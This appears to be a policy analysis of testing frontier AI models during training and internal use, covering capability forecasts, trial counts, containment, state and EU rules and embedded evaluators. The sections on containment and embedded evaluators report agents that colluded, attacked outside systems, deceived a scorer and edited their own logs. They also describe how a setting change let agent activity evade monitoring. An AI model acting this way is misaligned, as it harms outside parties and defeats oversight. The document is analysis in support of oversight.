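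METR used a forecast differently in its report on GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max. It had earlier concluded that modest further development beyond GPT‑5 was very unlikely to reach dangerous levels of AI research or self-replication unless the trend broke sharply. METR then assessed whether the new model was the kind of modest improvement it had expected, and extended the forecast by six months. This approach gives some assurance about checkpoints that don't exist yet, provided progress stays on trend.

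In 2026, AI progress was faster than some forecasts. On 14 January, Cotra predicted the best model's time horizon on software tasks at the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Claude Opus 4.5 was then at about five hours. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

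The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the five hours for Opus 4.5 were exact, Opus 4.6 could represent anything from about a tenth of a doubling to 3.7 doublings. A forecaster can learn little from this about whether the trend has broken.

The growth rate of models' time horizons is better established than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added the uncertainty in human completion times to METR's analysis and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. With a doubling every four months, a factor of 2.3 is nearly five months of progress. A company could therefore be fairly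 sure how fast its models are approaching a threshold, but its estimate of when they will cross it could be off by months. The doubling time could also change if METR had stronger people try the harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

Equal steps on the scale are also not equally hard. Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Moving from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who measured a model's early progress across the easy stretch and assumed the same speed afterwards would predict too much progress.

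A forecast for one field may not hold in another, so a company shouldn't forecast biology scores from a trend in programming, in either direction. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. Its fourth measure showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it had little power to detect one.

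Forecasts are therefore more useful for detecting problems than for ruling them out. If a model scores far above a good forecast, either the test is faulty or the model has improved unexpectedly, and both are worth investigating immediately. A score within a wide forecast range is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

### How many trials it takes

Small changes between checkpoints are hard to measure because each attempt is partly a matter of luck. Suppose a model used to succeed on about 50% of attempts and the testers want to notice if this has risen to 55%. By the usual standards, they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance (known as 80% power) of detecting a real rise. The number of independent trials they need for each checkpoint is approximately

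n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,570

The first two figures are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The 0.25 is the variance of a single attempt at a success rate near one half (0.5 × 0.5), and the 0.05 is the difference they want to detect. Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number of attempts needed.

| Rise to detect, from about 50% | Trials per checkpoint |
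| --- | --- |
| 20 points | 98 |
| 10 points | 392 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |
| 2 points | 9,810 |

Running 1,570 automated trials is affordable. At $10 each, the average UK AISI paid for its hacking tests, they cost $15,700, and testing 12 checkpoints in a 120-day training run costs about $190,000. But with 50 human participants in each group, the same formula gives a detectable difference of about 28 points, so a human trial of that size that finds no significant effect can easily have missed a gain that matters.

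The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 50 tasks about 31 times each learns accurately how a checkpoint performs on those 50 tasks, but much less about how it performs on the thousands of other tasks an employee might give it.

Pairing reduces the number of runs. Both checkpoints attempt the same tasks, and the testers look only at the tasks where the results differ. If the new checkpoint solves 10% of tasks that the old one failed, and fails 5% that the old one solved, then 15% of the tasks differ and the net gain is still 5 points. The 15% replaces 2 × 0.25 in the formula:

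n = 7.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 470

That is less than a third of 1,570. Pairing helps because most tasks are either easy for both checkpoints or too hard for both, so they add no noise. It wouldn't help if both checkpoints had a 50% chance of solving every task, because their results would differ half the time and the answer would again be 1,570.

Testing in stages saves more. The team could run half of the 470 tasks and stop if the new checkpoint isn't ahead. If performance hasn't changed, the team would stop about half the time and need some 350 runs on average. If performance has really risen by 5 points, it would stop by mistake only about 2% of the time. The same reasoning applies on a larger scale, where the team can use the results of quick tests to decide when to spend specialists' time on slow ones.

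A company that runs many tests will also get many false alarms. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

The tests produce an average of one false alarm per checkpoint, or 12 in the 120-day run. The company could lower each test's false-alarm rate to 0.25%, which brings the chance of any false alarm at a checkpoint back to about 5%, but each test would then need 1.9 times as many trials to keep the same power. Repeating only the tests that raise an alarm, with fresh runs, takes fewer trials. But if a real rise has an 80% chance of showing up each time, it has only a 64% chance of showing up twice, so the repeat should use more trials than the original.

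How strict a developer should be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. A false alarm takes up a few days of specialists' time, while a missed rise in capability could give employees access to a dangerous model. For the most serious risks, a developer should probably be stricter and accept more false alarms.

Testers can easily miss a slow rise if they compare each checkpoint only with the one before. With 470 paired tasks and the same 15% of results differing, they have about a 20% chance of detecting a 2-point gain. After five such gains the model is 10 points better, but testers may not have detected any of them. They should therefore also compare each checkpoint with a fixed reference, ideally the last checkpoint that had a full evaluation, because they would almost certainly detect a 10-point difference.

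### Tests hard enough for new models

Running more trials doesn't help set an upper bound on a model's abilities if the model solves every task. In June 2026, METR ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound, but couldn't get one. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this judgment partly on the general trend and on a small amount of information from Anthropic.

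By September, METR was using a different kind of test. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had 10 business days of access and used five tasks. In one task, a constrained version of a public contest, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. In another, it had to assess a set of conceptual arguments. A speed contest has no maximum score, so it can still distinguish between two checkpoints that would both pass an ordinary test.

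METR then published a broader update on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, assess public models on work relevant to AI research and conclude that their capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding.

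In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff judged none of them useful. Yet Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true only if the bar is lower than real usefulness. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work like this to remain hard to establish.

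Such tests are valuable because they cover what earlier ones left out, but they don't suit a ten-day schedule. Experts have to read and score every answer, and a few dozen scores can reveal only large changes. A developer could use these tests at major points, such as the end of pretraining and the start of internal use, and rely on automatic tests in between.

New tasks are also expensive to prepare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers 50 new tasks that each take a person 32 hours. Having two people do each task to measure how long it takes would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Outside groups have trouble keeping up even with released models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR may measure some models late or skip them because its capacity is limited. METR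 could therefore hardly test 12 checkpoints of each model. Developers can afford the tasks and the staff, and could share the cost of tasks they all need.

Harder tests may still fail to measure how well models do real work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, the task lengths implied by METR's benchmark are 33 times those that OpenAI measured internally and 41 times those from Google. If task lengths double every four months, a factor of 33 is about 20 months of progress.

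Naam takes this as evidence that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do. The objection is fair for forecasts of how much research AI will automate, but weaker for a warning level for hacking, where the dangerous task often has a clear, checkable goal. A developer could address the objection by adding recent tasks from its own employees to the tests, with a record of how people solved them.

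### Keeping the tests contained

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing, rather than ones its employees were using for ordinary work, attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of hacking tasks. The agents ran on several models, including GPT‑5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

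OpenAI meant to keep the agents separate, but they found a way to communicate through a shared service. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of a fault in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

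The incident also undermines calculations that treat test runs as independent. When agents share their findings, a thousand runs may provide far less information than a thousand independent ones. Some agents also altered the record of their own actions. METR found such changes, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it assessed. Testers who rely on transcripts to catch cheating need a copy that the model can't alter.

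METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their dataset also lacked a small part of the activity. The investigation did not cover two related sets of events: earlier incidents during training, and a later breach on 19 July that affected OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to an OpenAI report that dprkay links to, the breach happened during evaluations on the same benchmark.

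Claude models were also under test when they broke into real computer systems in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

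A waiting period that exempts safety testing would have prevented none of these incidents. To make a capability test informative, testers remove safeguards, allow large budgets and ask the model to attack something, which also makes the test dangerous. Testing during training means running such tests more often and on versions whose behaviour the company knows less well.

The two companies' experience suggests several precautions. Testers can confirm before each run that the environment has no route to the internet, and can give every agent its own copy of services such as software repositories. They can check that each task is solvable, so that fewer agents have a reason to cheat. Because the message board was active for days, long runs need someone on duty with the authority to stop every agent at once.

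Tests of an isolated model can underestimate its abilities, because without internet access it may fail a task that an employee's version could complete. For research tasks, a stored copy of the internet, like the one OpenAI gave its Navier–Stokes agents, makes up part of the difference. For hacking, testers can build realistic targets inside the closed environment, though this takes more work than using ordinary software as the target. A developer that tests every ten days can reuse these targets for each checkpoint, but would need to have them ready before the first test with safeguards removed, which may come months before any employee uses the model.

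## Rules, reports and outside access for unreleased models

Developers that test during training or before internal use have mostly been following their own policies. California and New York require large developers to describe how they manage the risks of internal use, but neither state requires a model to pass a test before employees use it. The EU's code of practice calls for evaluations throughout a model's life, though its strictest standards apply only at release. Officials learn little about unreleased models under any of these rules, which is one reason outside evaluators have begun to work inside the companies.

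### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company counts as a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to be this large.

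A company must publish a report on a model only when it "deploys" the model, which means making it available to a third party for use. Giving access to employees or outside testers doesn't count. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners would count, because they received it for security work rather than mainly to evaluate it.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the company sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal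 use.

SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to the developer, and a company whose framework requires few assessments will have few to summarise. The public can't read the summaries. An earlier version of the bill would have made assessments of internal models public, but amendments removed this requirement, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

A model can also go from first internal use to release in the three months between summaries, since Anthropic's internal models were about two months ahead of its public ones on average. If Anthropic had filed a summary on 23 February 2026, the day before its staff got Mythos Preview, the next would have been due on 23 May, 46 days after the company published the model's system card.

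New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same definitions as California's law and the same default schedule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), gives officials somewhat more power than California's law. A developer that wants a different reporting schedule needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with this office and renew it at least every two years. The office can also write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so it could fill some of the gaps in the law.

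Both states require developers to report critical safety incidents, including those that arise from internal use. California allows 15 days from discovery, and New York allows 72 hours from when the developer has reason to believe an incident has occurred. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or harm from an actual catastrophe, which both laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, which counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic probably wouldn't have had to report it under either definition when an early version of Mythos Preview shut down other people's jobs or published internal code.

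*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a third state measure, Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers to have their compliance independently audited every year. Such an audit can establish whether a company followed its framework, but a company can easily comply with a weak one.

### What the EU code adds

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission could begin to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

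A developer that signs the code has to choose trigger points for evaluations throughout a model's life and justify them in its framework. It can base them on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, the computing power available to the running model, or "affordances", meaning the tools and systems the model can reach. These cover nearly everything that causes a timing or elicitation gap. For example, giving staff access to a model changes user access, a larger token budget changes computing power, and connecting the model to the company's code changes affordances.

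The evaluations at these points can be "lighter-touch", such as automated tests, but the company must do a full assessment at least before it places the model on the market. For the full assessment, the code's appendix on evaluation requires testers to match the model's expected use, for example with equivalent scaffolding and tools. It also gives 20 business days as a guideline for how much time evaluators need, though few outside testers have had that long.

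The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the appendix's standards, so a developer could give a new checkpoint to employees after a few automated tests in a basic harness. The rule on matching scaffolds would apply only at release, although it is needed more before internal use to limit the elicitation gap, because employees are likely to have the strongest tools. The code also lets a developer reuse parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate. This is sensible, but it relies on the same kind of argument OpenAI made for o1's near-final checkpoint.

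| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 training operations | The same, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Assessment for internal use | Set by the developer's framework | Set by the developer's framework | Lighter tests at trigger points the developer chooses |
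| What release requires | A public report | A public report | A full assessment |
| What officials receive on internal use | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Mainly the developer's framework |
| Applies from | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement a year later |

### Whether the AI Act reaches internal use

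The code matters for unreleased models only if the AI Act covers them, which *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) treats as an open question. The difficulty is that the Act has different wording for AI systems and the models inside them. It applies to companies that put an AI system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system for the company's own use. But for general-purpose models, it refers only to placing them on the market, and a company doesn't obviously do that with a model it keeps to itself.

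Kwon and Casper (2026) argue in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, could bring internally used models under the Act. It says that when a developer builds its model into a system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". Employees nearly always use a model through a scaffold connected to company systems, so most models in serious internal use would count as placed on the market. The argument is weakened by the fact that a recital helps courts interpret a law but isn't binding by itself.

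Two exceptions might still exclude internal models. The first covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service. Kwon and Casper interpret this exception as ending when internal use begins. The second covers systems that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. They argue that speeding up the development of commercial models doesn't qualify. The word "sole" supports their argument, because a model used to repair both payroll software and training code has more than one purpose.

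The Act is also harder to apply because several leading developers do most of their work in the United States. Pistillo examines whether it might apply because a company using the system is located in the EU, or because the system's output is used there. The second basis could matter for a model that employees use only in San Francisco, but a court would have to decide how directly the output must reach Europe.

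Even if the Act applies, it is unclear what officials would receive. Kwon and Casper write that for purely internal systems, officials would mainly see the developer's framework, a high-level description of its procedures, because the detailed report on each model is due only when the company places the model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if an internal model counts as placed on the market, the detailed report should be due as well. The Commission could settle this with guidance. Until it does, a developer has a reasonable legal argument for not sending the detailed report.

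### Research that is also ordinary work

Kwon and Casper trace these problems to an assumption borrowed from product law, that a company first develops something and then deploys it. OpenAI's staff used early versions of GPT‑5.3‑Codex to debug the model's own training. The model was in use while it was still in development, so it is unclear whether a rule that exempts research but regulates use would cover it.

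The American state laws use "extensive" internal use as a threshold, but neither defines "extensive". It could refer to the number of employees, the length of time, the amount of computing power, or how much the company relies on the results. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill from 2025, has a larger gap. It defines deployment as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model without complying does not apply to a model that never leaves the company.

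Kwon and Casper discuss two better ways to decide when rules should apply to an unreleased model. A functional rule would apply when a model does consequential work, has access to sensitive infrastructure or runs with fewer safeguards. This would target the right cases, but regulators would depend on the company to describe them. A mechanical rule could instead apply when the total computing power a model uses in operation passes a set limit, which would be easier to verify and harder to game.

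The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes project wrote about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. At a steady rate, they would have passed an illustrative limit of 10 billion tokens in about 7 hours. The same limit would also apply to a company whose staff only used the model to draft emails, but not to a single agent with access to the model weights. Combining the two rules would probably work best, with a computing limit as a backstop for companies that understate their use.

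A single assessment can also become outdated as a model changes. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January and then changes daily through February, with further fine-tuning, new tools and new ways of working. By March it may be much more capable, although no single change was large enough to require a new assessment. The company might also have made several variants, each developing differently. Under both state laws and the EU code, the developer largely decides which changes are material.

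The remedy for slow drift between checkpoints would help here too. A rule could require developers to compare the current version, in its current scaffold, with the last fully assessed version. Regulators would still need someone to verify the comparison.

Verification is difficult because outsiders see little evidence of an unreleased model, whereas users, reviewers and competitors notice what a released model can do. Regulators often cannot ask about an internal model until they know it exists, and they may have no right to know until they can show that the law covers it. New York's disclosure statements will identify the developers but not their internal models. The quarterly summaries contain the company's conclusions but not the underlying test data, and neither state has an independent way to check them.

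SB 53 partly makes up for this by protecting employees who report serious risks, if their job is to assess or manage such risks. New York's law has no equivalent. SB 53's protections are valuable, but they work only if an employee recognises the problem and accepts some risk to their career.

### A risk report and a model that opened the same day

Anthropic's policy covers internal use more directly than the laws do. Its regular risk reports are supposed to include internal models that add significant risk, whether or not the company plans to release them. The first difficult case was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic opened to staff on February 24, 2026, the same day it published that month's risk report. Observers asked whether the model belonged in the report.

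The system card that Anthropic published six weeks later supports either answer. It rated misalignment risk "very low", which suggests that the new model didn't add a significant amount, but it also rated the risk higher than for earlier models.

Anthropic later admitted that it hadn't known how risky the early versions were, which points to a flaw in the rule. A company can't say whether a model's risk is significant before measuring it, and it knows least on the first day of internal use. On that day, Anthropic had the results of a 24-hour review. Leaving the model out of the report may have been consistent with the policy, but readers had no way to know that a much stronger model was already in use.

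A better rule for wide internal use would be the policy's test for releases: whether a model is significantly more capable than those in the last report. Under that rule, the company would have had to provide an explanation for Mythos Preview in February instead of April. The explanation could have been short and uncertain, and left out details that might help competitors. Outsiders would still have learned that the report's conclusions were about an older model.

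Anthropic's August report covered the unreleased Model 2, so the policy can lead to reporting on internal models, at least when the company has had time to study them. The policy is weakest in the period between two reports.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded assessment gives independent evaluators roughly an employee's access, usually in the developer's offices. They can use internal systems, interview staff and read documents such as incident reports and agent logs. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators should have the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company should grant requests for more information unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with the evaluators.

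METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. Changing one software setting made an agent's activity look as if it came from outside Claude Code, so the monitoring missed it. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know the company's infrastructure. The monitoring also didn't cover subagents, which an agent starts to handle parts of a task. Anthropic fixed that within a day.

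A tester who can only send requests to a model through an API could not have found either fault, because both were in the software around the model. Company statistics don't always reveal such faults either. OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of its internal agents' activity went unmonitored, but its monitors for the models' written reasoning weren't running on the cybersecurity tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

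Embedded evaluators can also follow a model through training. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3 in which the model mentioned that it might be under evaluation about 2% of the time early in reinforcement learning and over 20% later. If a model stops writing down the reasoning behind such behaviour by the end of training, someone who tests only the final checkpoint may see nothing unusual.

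Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can access, and model alignment. They list capabilities only among other possible uses. That order makes sense after the incidents of 2026, but it leaves out the most direct way to measure the timing and elicitation gaps. An evaluator with employee-like access could run the last tested checkpoint and the one in use, each in both the evaluation harness and the company's best scaffold. Outsiders can rarely do this because they have neither the newest weights nor the internal tools.

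The best schedule depends on how fast the company's systems change. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but its findings soon go out of date, and evaluators may run out of time. The investigation at OpenAI was supposed to last two days and took six. If a company chooses when visits happen, it may arrange them mainly when it expects good results. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a continuous presence, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes. Other industries have precedents, including American nuclear plants, where the regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each site.

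Anthropic has committed to giving an outside team ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has promised evaluators employee-like access. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic later in the year, which was longer than either earlier visit but still temporary. All these arrangements are voluntary, so a developer with more to hide can decline them.

### Security, independence and redaction

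Embedded evaluators see more confidential information than outside testers do, and may overhear things unrelated to their work. A company can reduce the risk of leaks by giving them company laptops, logging their activity and restricting what they take away. It can also ask them not to join a competitor for some time afterwards, much as some American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Working on site is safer than remote testing in one respect, because the company doesn't have to provide sensitive access over the internet.

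Too much supervision would defeat the purpose of outside access, because evaluators who need an escort for every conversation, or whose notes the company controls, can't easily follow up an unexpected finding. The work is also expensive. The AI-assisted analysis of the OpenAI incident cost about $400,000 in API credits. The few organisations able to do such work would also have to take staff from other projects.

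Evaluators' independence is harder to protect during a long stay at a company. They may become friendly with its staff, hope for a job there or worry that a harsh report will end their access. Rotating evaluators helps, but each new one has to learn the company's systems. For a small organisation, having colleagues outside the company review the findings seems a better compromise. Charnock and colleagues also say that evaluators should have no significant commercial ties to the developer and that no payment should depend on the results.

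Control over publication may matter most, because the public can use only published findings. Under the agreement for the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except an agreed description of the work. At Anthropic, redactions removed most of the evidence METR found most informative about the pace of progress.

Charnock and colleagues propose a narrower right to redact. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluators would control the text and state whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Amodei has proposed similar limits, but a company could still withhold "commercially sensitive" material. That exception is broad, because data on how quickly a company improves its models are valuable to competitors. Anthropic could probably have made many of the same redactions under Amodei's rule.

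A confidential report to government would avoid part of this conflict. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious concerns first to a senior safety employee and then to the board. If the company still failed to act, evaluators could send a largely unredacted report to a government body. California already has a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk, and New York will have one in January. Neither state's law requires evaluators' findings to go through its channel, but developers could agree to include them with their own summaries. This would give officials a first independent check on what the companies report.
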